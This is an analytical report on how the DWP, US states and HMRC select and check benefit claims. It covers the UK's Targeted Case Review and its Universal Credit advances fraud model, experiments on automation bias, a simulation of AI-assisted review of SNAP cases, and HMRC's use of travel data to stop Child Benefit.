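DWP started Targeted Case Review in February 2022 to deal with the fraud and error that had built up in Universal Credit during the pandemic, when it suspended some of its checks. Stevens writes in *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* that the programme built on an earlier exercise to verify 900,000 awards from that period. It grew from seven agents to about 6,000 in three years. By January 2025, about 2,600 of them worked for TP, an outsourcing company formerly called Teleperformance.

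The first agents reviewed claims drawn at random. According to DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), a paper for the programme's board, in June 2022 they were due to start reviewing claims picked by risk rules. The National Audit Office explains that these rules search claim data for activity, behaviour or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error. DWP still picks some claims at random to check that no new type of error is spreading.

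The agent first checks whether the claim is suitable for review and whether the claimant needs extra help, such as a home visit or an introductory call, then asks for evidence through the claimant's online journal. The auditors give no standard list of documents, but undeclared earnings, partners and savings were the largest causes of overpayment in 2024-25, so an agent has good reason to ask about all three.

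The claimant has two weeks to reply, usually by uploading documents. Agents can send reminders or pause a review if, for example, the claimant is in hospital. DWP may suspend payments to anyone who misses the deadline, even if the award was correct.

Once the evidence arrives, the agent studies it and interviews the claimant by phone. If the award is wrong, the agent arranges for DWP to correct the overpayment or underpayment. Suspected fraud goes to a separate team. TP's agents have no authority to decide entitlement, so they pass any case that needs a decision to DWP staff.

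### What the reviews find

| | 2022-23 (from August) | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 25,000 | 202,000 | 924,000 |
| Expected hit rate | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Actual hit rate | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Expected savings | £9 million | £115 million | £401 million |
| Estimated savings achieved | £14 million | £89 million | £478 million |

The hit rate, which is the share of reviewed claims in which agents find an error, has been below DWP's expectation every year, but total savings reached £581 million, more than the expected £525 million.

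DWP's random sample for the national statistics found errors in 24% of Universal Credit claims in 2024-25, so the targeted reviews found errors in a smaller share of claims than random selection did. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare, because the random sample counts even errors of little more than 10p, while the reviews are aimed at larger ones. This explanation is reasonable. DWP also said in its October 2024 equality analysis that targeting raises the share of claims found to be wrong by about 12 percentage points.

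If that gain applied to the 20% hit rate, agents would find errors in about 8% of claims picked at random. DWP could test this with the randomly picked claims that the same agents already review, but the auditors do not give a separate hit rate for them.

At a hit rate of 20%, 100,000 reviews find 20,000 incorrect claims and put 80,000 correctly paid claimants through a check. By the same calculation, agents reviewed about 740,000 people's claims in 2024-25 without finding an error, though they may have missed errors in a few of them.

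Each review cost DWP about £311 on average over the three years, excluding the claimant's time. Groups that advise claimants questioned whether DWP needs all the information it asks for and whether vulnerable people get enough help to supply it. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) questioned how DWP could keep the process fair, drawing on interviews with 22 claimants who had been reviewed. Interviews with 22 people can identify problems but cannot show how common they are. In *Targeted case reviews*, Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) had already argued that DWP itself needs a fair process, because the programme could otherwise lose its legitimacy.

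Better selection would help claimants as well as DWP. With a hit rate of 30%, DWP could find the same 20,000 errors in about 66,700 reviews, and about 33,300 fewer correctly paid people would face a review.

### How DWP estimates savings

DWP's main measure of success is the money saved. DWP calculates this by taking the past overpayments it has found, subtracting an allowance for debts it will not recover, and adding the future overpayments it believes it has prevented.

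Suppose a review finds that Ms Dunn has been overpaid £148.50 a month for six months, or £891 in all. If DWP expects to recover 80% of such debts, it counts £712.80 as a saving. If it also assumes that the error would have lasted another year, it adds £1,782, for a total saving of £2,494.80. If it assumes only six more months, the total falls to £1,603.80. (The 80% and both periods are invented.) Much of the estimate therefore depends on how long the error would have continued, which DWP cannot observe.

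DWP changed its assumptions about recovery and duration in 2023-24. As a result, an overpayment detected from 2024-25 onwards counts as a larger saving than the same overpayment detected earlier, so savings for different years are not strictly comparable.

DWP also revised its allowance for indirect effects, such as people who seem to have closed their claims because DWP began checking them. Some of them may have been entitled to the money but given up. DWP's £130 million correction to its 2024-25 fraud estimate shows that people who fail to supply evidence are not always dishonest.

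DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives expected savings of over £1 billion from the first million or so reviews, well above the auditors' £581 million. The auditors count savings in the year DWP achieves them, so the larger figure probably includes money that the same reviews will save later. DWP spent about £358 million on the programme over the three years. By March 2025 it had saved about £1.60 for each pound spent, and the ratio should rise as further savings come in.

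In November 2026 DWP put the savings from the programme at £1.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The article does not specify whether this total includes future savings. It also cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab that puts the hit rate at 21%, which suggests little change since 2024-25.

DWP originally hoped the reviews would save £2 billion by 2026-27, and later raised the target to £13.6 billion by March 2030. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a summary of correspondence with Parliament, gives a newer figure of £14.6 billion by 2030-31. That figure also includes savings from new legal powers, so it is not simply a higher target for the reviews.

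### The model for Universal Credit advances

DWP uses Targeted Case Review to find errors in awards it is already paying, and applies a model to advances before it pays them. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP used to see claimants in person before paying an advance, but fraud became a serious problem once people could apply online. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

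DWP trains the model on past requests for advances and their outcomes. The training data include earlier fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. When someone asks for an advance, the model compares the details of the claim with the patterns it has learned and estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who approves or declines it.

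According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, the caseworker does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. This should reduce automation bias. A claimant whose request for an advance is declined can make another, and the decision does not settle the Universal Credit claim. When the caseworker approves a flagged request, the median delay is one day, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

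The model's estimated savings are small, at £4.4 million over three years. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from DWP's then permanent secretary, reports that staff declined about 7,000 requests flagged by the model in that time, or 2,300 a year. The saving is about £630 per declined request. DWP cannot separate the cost of the model from its other spending on data analytics, so nobody outside the department can tell whether it has paid for itself. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the low savings cast doubt on whether the tool is proportionate.

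DWP says the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. But its estimates for 2021-22 (£20 million to £85 million) and 2024-25 (£0 to £60 million) overlap. Schofield explained that DWP infers them from wider fraud statistics because it has no formal random checking programme for advances. Other controls also changed over the period, so the figures are weak evidence of the model's effect.

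### The comparison with random selection

The National Audit Office reports that DWP found the model to be about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives the exact figure as 2.9 times.

DWP mixes some low-risk requests into the work it sends to caseworkers. It combines the results for these requests with those for a random sample of high-risk requests, then compares the share that staff find fraudulent in this combined sample with the share among all high-risk requests.

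DWP says it combined the two parts of the sample "in equal proportions", which is ambiguous. If half the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, and the model could appear at most twice as effective as the sample. To get a figure of 2.9, DWP must have taken the same fraction of each group or weighted the results. Either method would make the sample a fair substitute for random selection.

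However, the share of flagged people who are honest also depends on how common fraud is. If random checks found fraud in 2% of requests, about 94% of the people flagged by a model 2.9 times as effective would be legitimate claimants. If random checks found fraud in 20%, the figure would be 42%. DWP's assessment doesn't give the rate at which either random checks or the model found fraud.

A random comparison group is also needed because past referrals can make fraud look more common in the groups that staff checked most. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 requests, with 200 fraudulent ones in each group. Staff check 1,000 requests from the first group and 200 from the second, choosing at random within each. They find about 20 frauds in the first group and four in the second. If the training data treat every unchecked request as honest, fraud will seem five times as common in the first group.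 The model will then flag that group more often, staff will find more fraud there, and the next version will repeat the error because it is trained on those results.

DWP withholds its description of the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how DWP treats unchecked requests in that data. Random checks can show how much fraud there is among people the model would not have selected, but they can't correct for caseworkers' prejudice or mistakes. DWP counts a referral as correct when a caseworker declines the advance, so if staff tend to distrust a certain kind of document, the model may learn to flag requests that include it.

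### Which claimants the model flags

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier assessment, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP released that assessment to the Public Law Project under freedom of information law. The assessment published in July 2025 covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025.

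DWP compares groups by the share of requests that the model flags and the share of flagged requests that caseworkers then decline. It divides each group's figure by that of the largest comparable group, so a ratio of 1.00 means no difference. It treats a difference as large enough to matter if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of being flagged | Likelihood that a flagged request is declined |
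|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

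The result for people aged 55 to 65 matters more than the 49.24 for those aged 66 and over, who made only 0.1% of the requests. Suppose the model flags 100 requests from people aged 35 to 44 and staff decline half of them. If both groups made the same number of requests, the model would flag 280 from people aged 55 to 65, and staff would decline about 81 of those. About 199 legitimate claimants in the older group would have their payments delayed, compared with 50 in the younger group.

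Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, but staff declined flagged requests from the two groups at about the same rate. The flags were therefore about equally accurate for both groups. Non-UK nationals making legitimate requests were still much more likely to face a check.

DWP regards a result as good when both ratios are above 1.00 or both are below it, so it was satisfied with the results for couples. This test is too generous, because the model flagged couples almost as often as single people, but couples' flagged requests were only about a quarter as likely to be declined. That result is nearly as poor as the one for people over 65, which DWP accepted needed attention.

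DWP takes matching ratios to suggest that the model flags each group in line with how common fraud is in that group. But the second ratio covers only flagged requests, so it doesn't measure how common fraud is across the whole group. To measure that, DWP would need enough random checks in each group to compare them.

DWP could test age but not the other eight characteristics protected by equality law: sex, race, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Questions about these eight are optional, and DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered. Too few of the people flagged had answered. The figures for illness and couples are not substitutes for data on disability and marriage, because the law defines those differently. Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, complained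 that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

DWP concluded that concerns of discrimination were minimal and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities. It sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July, with a *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information from DWP had satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This rules out the most direct form of bias, but a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often if it relies on other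 details they tend to share.

### A trial model for choosing reviews

Until recently, DWP chose claims for Targeted Case Review by simple rules or at random. In November 2026 IBTimes UK reported that DWP was testing a machine-learning model to choose them. Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's permanent secretary, described the model as a way to help officials prioritise cases. She promised that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

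DWP's main defence is that its staff will always decide the cases. It also argues that some selection criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Human decisions are a safeguard against a model wrongly ending an award, but they do not protect claimants from the review itself, because selection alone triggers the request for evidence and the two-week deadline.

The Administrative Fairness Lab objects to the stress that reviews cause people whose claims turn out to be correct, and fears that biased historical data could affect which cases are chosen. The lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals. The July 2025 figures for the advances model support this for older people and foreign nationals, but the model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than others. Big Brother Watch also found disparities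 in DWP's pilot models.

Critics also object that claimants learn too little about why DWP selected them. Without revealing its criteria, DWP could tell people whether a model, a rule or random selection led to their review, and publish the share of the trial's reviews that found an error alongside the shares for rule-based and random selection. The public needs these figures to judge whether the model finds more errors in fewer reviews, which would mean fewer reviews of people who were paid correctly.

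DWP's transparency record for the advances model is a discouraging precedent. Trendall counted 17 fields in which DWP had withheld information because, it said, publication could help criminals. Selman points out that people can challenge a department's refusal to release information under freedom of information law, but have no similar way to challenge omissions from a transparency record.

### Underpayments and official errors

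The model for advances looks only for fraud, whereas agents in Targeted Case Review are also meant to correct underpayments such as Ms Dunn's.

But DWP judges the programme mainly by savings from overpayments, and a corrected underpayment adds nothing to that total. DWP also aims its selection at higher-value errors. The National Audit Office does not break down the hit rate by overpayment and underpayment, or by official and claimant error, so it is unclear how often the reviews help people in Ms Dunn's position.

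In February 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, criticised DWP's wider work on fraud and error for a similar bias. Dunton (2026) reports in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* that the committee found that DWP's published analysis of root causes had focused on claimants, although official error is largely within DWP's own control. Official errors caused £1.0 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2024-25, both higher than the year before.

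DWP replied that overpayments from official error are only 0.4% of benefit spending. That figure leaves out underpayments from official error, which come to about the same amount. In May the committee's chair asked DWP for specific actions on official error, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026), another summary of parliamentary correspondence.

Case-by-case reviews can also miss a fault in DWP's own rules. In Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone disabled, flawed DWP guidance led staff to record overpayments wrongly for about 26,000 carers. DWP then pursued some of them for money they did not owe. Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that DWP will have to review 200,000 cases to find everyone affected and expects this to take about two years.

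## Experiments and simulations on human checking

DWP's hit rates show how many errors its agents find, but not how many they miss. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing the right answer in every case beforehand. That is rarely possible in a live benefit system but easy in an experiment, where researchers can plant mistakes in a computer's output and count how many the checkers catch. Few of these experiments involve benefits staff, and the results depend heavily on who does the checking and the kind of mistake.

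### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

The experiment closest to benefits work tested caseworkers on the rules of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-assistance programme. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question. The researchers had set these suggestions in advance, and the share that were correct ranged from 53% to 100%.

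Unaided caseworkers scored 49%, while those shown chatbot suggestions scored 70% on average. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised scores by eight percentage points. But on the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers got questions wrong that they would probably have got right alone.

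Participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions whatever its quality. They also rejected good advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions when every suggestion was right. Warning staff to distrust such a tool might therefore lose as many right answers as it gained.

The questions came from errors that auditors had found in real SNAP cases, so the subject matter was realistic. However, these caseworkers advise applicants on many programmes and do not decide claims, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. A state official who works on SNAP every day would probably overrule more of the wrong suggestions. Unlike the participants, that official would also have a queue of claims waiting.

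### Checking figures taken from documents

Ms Dunn's misread payslip is a simpler test, because the reviewer has the document and only needs to compare it with the figure on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave a very similar task to 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through a website for paid online tasks. Participants saw a table from a company report and a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct.

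| Planted error | Similar error on a payslip | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | £1,520 for £1,250 | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong part of the table | Gross pay for net pay | About 77% |
| Figure that does not meet the rules for what counts | A payment that is not earnings under the benefit rules | 31% |

At these rates, reviewers would miss about 180 of 1,000 wages with wrong digits and about 690 of 1,000 errors that depended on the rules. An agency that tested its reviewers only on misread digits would therefore greatly overestimate how well they check.

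Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the others did. In benefits work a correction often takes far longer than typing a number, so staff could be more tempted to accept what is on the screen. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, although it was worth only 75p. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

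The participants were not officials, and no claimant would suffer if they were careless. Four of the seven figures that counted towards their results were wrong, compared with about one in eight of DWP's medical matches. Officials may be less alert than the participants because they see errors less often.

### Trained staff and field trials

Experiments with online workers may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task site, who had no stake in the result. The four studies with no evidence of the bias all used specialists doing a task from their own field. Three other studies with specialists and realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

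Training seems to reduce the bias without removing it, though the evidence here comes from two tasks that are not much like deciding a benefit claim. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice from a military identification system in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who were estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone was higher. The 7% rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates appeared to be less accurate when they had to hurry.

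Child protection is closer to benefits work. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some workers saw an algorithm's predictions when deciding which reports to investigate. The workers did not follow the predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. Their task resembles DWP's use of risk scores to choose claims for review more than it resembles checking a wage. The trial is good evidence that officials can combine a score with their own knowledge of a case.

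The best recent trial among people who decide benefit claims found no overall improvement from a generative AI tool. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave eight unemployment insurance adjudicators in Colorado a tool that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators worked through past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Six quality reviewers compared the drafts without knowing which the tool had helped to write. The tool saved an average of four seconds a claim, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers had no clear preference. Yet all eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and half believed it saved time.

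The reviewers also compared the adjudicators' unaided drafts with the questions that Colorado had originally sent on the same claims. They preferred the unaided drafts in 56% of comparisons and the original questions in 26%. The adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually good, or may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that others would assess their work. If Colorado had compared the tool-assisted drafts only with its original questions, it would have credited the tool with this improvement. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the trial did not measure how many errors an adjudicator would catch.

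### The VA employee who took 4.7 minutes a claim

No experiment puts reviewers under the workload of a busy benefits office, but an investigation at the VA shows how little checking a human approval may involve. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes an employee in Philadelphia who authorised about 85,300 disability claims in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, about 19 times the national average for the job. The employee was checking colleagues' decisions, not software output, and was usually the last person to see a claim before VA paid or refused it.

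The employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, while others in the same job spent about 21. At 21 minutes each, the 85,300 claims would have taken one full-time employee about 14 years.

The auditors randomly sampled 32 of the roughly 15,600 decisions that the employee authorised between January and June 2024. They found at least one error in 27 and estimated that about 13,200 of all the decisions (84%) contained an error. Because the sample was so small, the 84% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. It includes procedural mistakes that had no direct effect on the veteran's benefits. The auditors estimated at least $2.2 million in improper payments over the six months, and Task & Purpose reports that these included both overpayments and underpayments.

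One case is not enough to isolate the effect of speed. The auditors sampled only this employee's work, so their sample does not show how many errors slower colleagues let through. According to the office's director, the employee mostly handled claims that involved one to three conditions and that a supervisor had already screened for some kinds of error. Such claims should take less time. The auditors also found that some errors probably occurred because the employee had not opened the necessary documents, which is better evidence than the timings.

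VA's own quality reviewers had judged the employee's work satisfactory in all three years. They normally check three cases a month for each person in this job, and a senior official agreed that this might not be enough. But if 84% of decisions contained an error, a sample of three should have included two or three with errors nearly every month, so the small sample is a poor explanation for what the reviewers missed. They were probably counting fewer kinds of error than the auditors, or missing some errors they should have counted.

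In October 2023 the employee's manager set a limit of eight to ten authorisations an hour. That still allowed only six to eight minutes for each claim, and the employee sometimes exceeded the limit. VA reviewed the employee's work twice in 2024, but neither review established which documents the employee had opened.

### SNAP's error rate and the new charge on states

Some US states now hope AI can make this kind of last check in SNAP faster and more accurate. Until now, the federal government has paid the full cost of the food benefits.

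Each month, every state draws a random sample of households receiving SNAP. State auditors review each case file, interview the household and collect new evidence. The US Department of Agriculture uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, which is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of benefits issued. If a state issues $100 million, overpays $4 million and underpays $2 million, its error rate is 6%. The rate excludes small errors, up to a limit that was $56 in fiscal 2024.

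Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal budget law passed in 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of their SNAP benefit costs from October 2027, and more if the rate is higher. A state that issues $4 billion in benefits a year would pay nothing at 5.9% and $200 million at 6%. The law also cuts the federal contribution to administrative costs, according to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions*. States will therefore get less federal help to pay for reviewers when they need more of them.

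Congress allowed states with particularly high error rates to delay the charge for up to two years. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* calls this unfair to states with lower error rates and warns that some states may leave the programme.

Auditors sample only households that receive SNAP, so wrongly refusing a family does not raise a state's payment error rate. A state could therefore lower its rate by refusing doubtful claims, including some that it should pay.

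### Three designs for pre-payment review

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) uses a simulation to compare three methods of choosing what to check before a state pays. It starts from errors that auditors found in the 2024 quality-control samples and estimates how many each method would correct.

In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, using details such as household size, income and housing costs. Staff then check the highest-ranked cases for errors in certain categories, such as earned income or shelter costs. They cannot tell from the score whether a case contains an error or where it is.

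In AI-only review, a language model reads every case file, compares the documents with the caseworker's entries, the calculation and the state's policy, and flags specific discrepancies. If a caseworker had entered $1,520 from a payslip showing $1,250, the reviewer would see both figures without having to search the rest of the file.

In combined review, staff check all the AI flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags in order of risk.

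| Assumption | AI flag | Ordinary search of one category |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Errors it could reveal | Those visible in the file | Any in that category |
| Chance that a visible error gets a flag | 80% | Not applicable |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | Not applicable |
| Chance that staff correct an error when they check | 80% | 50% |

No language model was used, so the AI's accuracy is assumed rather than measured. Chohlas-Wood considers the figures plausible but says it is still an open question whether AI can find SNAP errors reliably.

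Suppose the files contain 100 errors that the AI could detect. It flags 80 of them and also raises 20 false flags. Staff then correct 80% of the 80 real errors it flagged, so the AI-only design corrects 64% of detectable errors. It corrects none of the errors that leave no trace in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned.

A state with a 10% error rate would have to eliminate more than 40% of its error money to get below 6%. If AI-only review corrects 64% of the detectable error money, at least 63% of all error money would have to be detectable for the state to get below that level.

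### Results of the simulation

Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 started with a simulated error rate of 6% or more. Combined review brought 26 of them below 6%, risk-based review 25 and AI-only review 19. The exception under combined review was the District of Columbia, which needed to eliminate about 57% of the dollar value of its errors but eliminated only 55%.

Risk-based and combined review both succeeded in 25 states. In the median state, risk-based review cost about seven times as much as combined review, although it was cheaper in three states.

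In California, AI-only review quickly reached the target, while risk-based review needed about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, AI-only review corrected all the errors it could but left the state's error rate above 6%, because too many of the errors were not visible in the file. The AI-only result depends heavily on Chohlas-Wood's judgement about which causes of error count as visible. AI-only review succeeded in 14 jurisdictions under a narrower definition and in all 27 under a broader one.

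### Where the cost advantage comes from

Much of the sevenfold difference follows from the assumptions. In the example above, staff check 100 flags in 500 minutes and correct 64 errors, so each correction takes about eight minutes. An ordinary search takes ten minutes and, when there is an error, finds it half the time. Even if every category searched contained an error, each correction would take 20 minutes. If only one in five did, each correction would take 100 minutes.

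Chohlas-Wood tested the result by changing one assumption at a time. In every test, combined review remained cheaper in most states, but the size of its advantage varied considerably.

| Changed assumption | Cost of risk-based review compared with combined review, median |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 times |
| Flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 times |
| Ordinary search takes 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| Risk model knows exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 times |
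| Ordinary search corrects 80% of errors | 2.8 times |

The simulation allows ten minutes for an ordinary search of one category, which looks too long. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood uses as a benchmark, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes a case, compared with 20 minutes in the simulation. Halving the search time roughly halved the cost ratio. If that pattern held at two and a half minutes a category, risk-based review would cost a little under twice as much as combined review. However, faster searches might find fewer errors, and the case study does not establish how many.

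None of the tests changed the share of flags that are correct. If only 40% were correct instead of 80%, staff would have to check twice as many flags to find the same number of real errors. That would add about as much work as doubling the time for each flag, which reduced the ratio to 4.2. More false flags could also make the results worse, because in the combined design a false flag takes a case out of the ordinary search, so staff would miss any other error in it.

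Human accuracy is just as important. The assumption that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check is close to the rate Beck and colleagues found for misread digits, but far above the 31% they found for errors that depended on rules. SNAP reviewers would probably do better than 31%, because they would have more training than online workers and a flag would direct them to the problem, but 80% may still be too optimistic for disputes about policy. When Chohlas-Wood reduced the assumed rate to 60%, combined review succeeded in 24 jurisdictions.

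The simulation also assumes that staff dismiss every false flag, so a false flag never turns a correct award into a wrong one. The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues gives reason to doubt that assumption. If reviewers wrongly accepted a fifth of the 20 false flags in the example, they would introduce four new errors while correcting 64. The simulation also assumes that an agency has enough staff to check its flags, but at SSA many earnings alerts have waited about two years.

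The public data also leave out households that auditors found to be ineligible, so the simulation's starting error rates are generally a few percentage points below the official ones. Some states would therefore find it harder to get below 6% than the results suggest.

Checking costs little compared with the charge a state would avoid. Risk-based review reached the target in almost as many jurisdictions as combined review, and many states already use predictive models to choose SNAP cases to review. Given these results, a state does not need an unproven AI tool to justify checking more cases before it pays, though a good tool could make checking much cheaper.

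Chohlas-Wood's simulation does not include wrongful refusals, delays, or the burden on applicants who have to send more documents because of a mistaken flag. A state could therefore reproduce the simulation's results exactly while refusing more eligible families.

### States adopting AI for SNAP

US states are already spending millions of dollars on "untested" AI systems that scan applications for possible mistakes before benefits go out, according to the business news programme Marketplace. In June, advocates told Axios that there was little evidence of safeguards (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

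Michigan has begun using AI so it can review more SNAP cases, an official told state senators in March (States Newsroom, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). In New York City, a tool looks for mismatches in calculations before staff process a case, an official said in a report carried by ArcaMax. This is similar to the AI flags in the simulation. Florida's legislative leaders set aside $4 million for an AI contract in SNAP (Garcia, *Florida may hire an AI vendor*). None of these accounts gives a detection rate or the share of flags that were correct.

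In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the ACLU asks for evidence that the state's tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. It also asks whether Michigan obtained federal approval before using the tool. It worries most that the new charge gives states an incentive to wrongly deny benefits.

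US states already hold much of the evidence they would need to measure how accurately their tools flag errors in SNAP cases. Their auditors review a random sample of cases every month, so a state could run its tool on those files and count how many of the known errors it flags and how many of its flags are false. The state would need a separate sample of refused claims to find out whether the tool leads staff to refuse eligible families.

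## Two case histories: HMRC child benefit and Michigan unemployment insurance

Auditors and courts have documented two cases in which mistaken flags cost people money, a harm that Chohlas-Wood's simulation leaves out. In 2025 HMRC stopped Child Benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested they had left the UK. In Michigan, a computer system wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

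### Why a missing return looked like emigration

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a newborn and the child's 16th birthday. It relies on parents to report a move abroad, and some never do. In 2021 HMRC realised that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, held travel records that might help find these parents. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

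The Home Office compared flight records with HMRC's list of claimants and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The records came mainly from Advance Passenger Information, the passenger details that airlines must send to the Home Office before an international flight, so a person who falls ill and misses the flight can still appear to have left. The UK does not currently collect border control data on people leaving, and the systems the Home Office uses for sharing do not hold its data on people arriving.

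The records would show a departure but no return for a parent who flew from Manchester to Paris and came home by ferry, or for a family who flew out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and drove across the border. A few travel records were also wrong or had been matched to the wrong person. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

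### From pilot to rollout

HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024, using a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax, for signs of a UK job during or after the apparent absence. If they found any, HMRC did not contact the family. The check could not help self-employed parents and might not have helped Ms Dunn, whose employer had not reported her pay.

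HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claims, stopped payment on all of them and found 61% ineligible. It saw this as support for stopping payments immediately, because its other Child Benefit checks found fraud or error in about 50% of enquiries. But 1,411 families lost their payments while they proved they were eligible.

The full exercise began in August 2025 with three changes. The most damaging was moving the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end of the enquiry, long after payment had stopped. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that 15 investigators had run the pilot and that HMRC then received money for 180 more staff. HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and moved the PAYE check because it decided the check was too difficult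 for them.

HMRC also replaced its letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA) with a much longer one. HMRC needed more information from claimants whose rights depended on the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the longer letter to everyone flagged for travel to an EEA country, including British citizens.

In the third change, which was unplanned, the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, the match could flag a parent for a long trip taken before the child was born.

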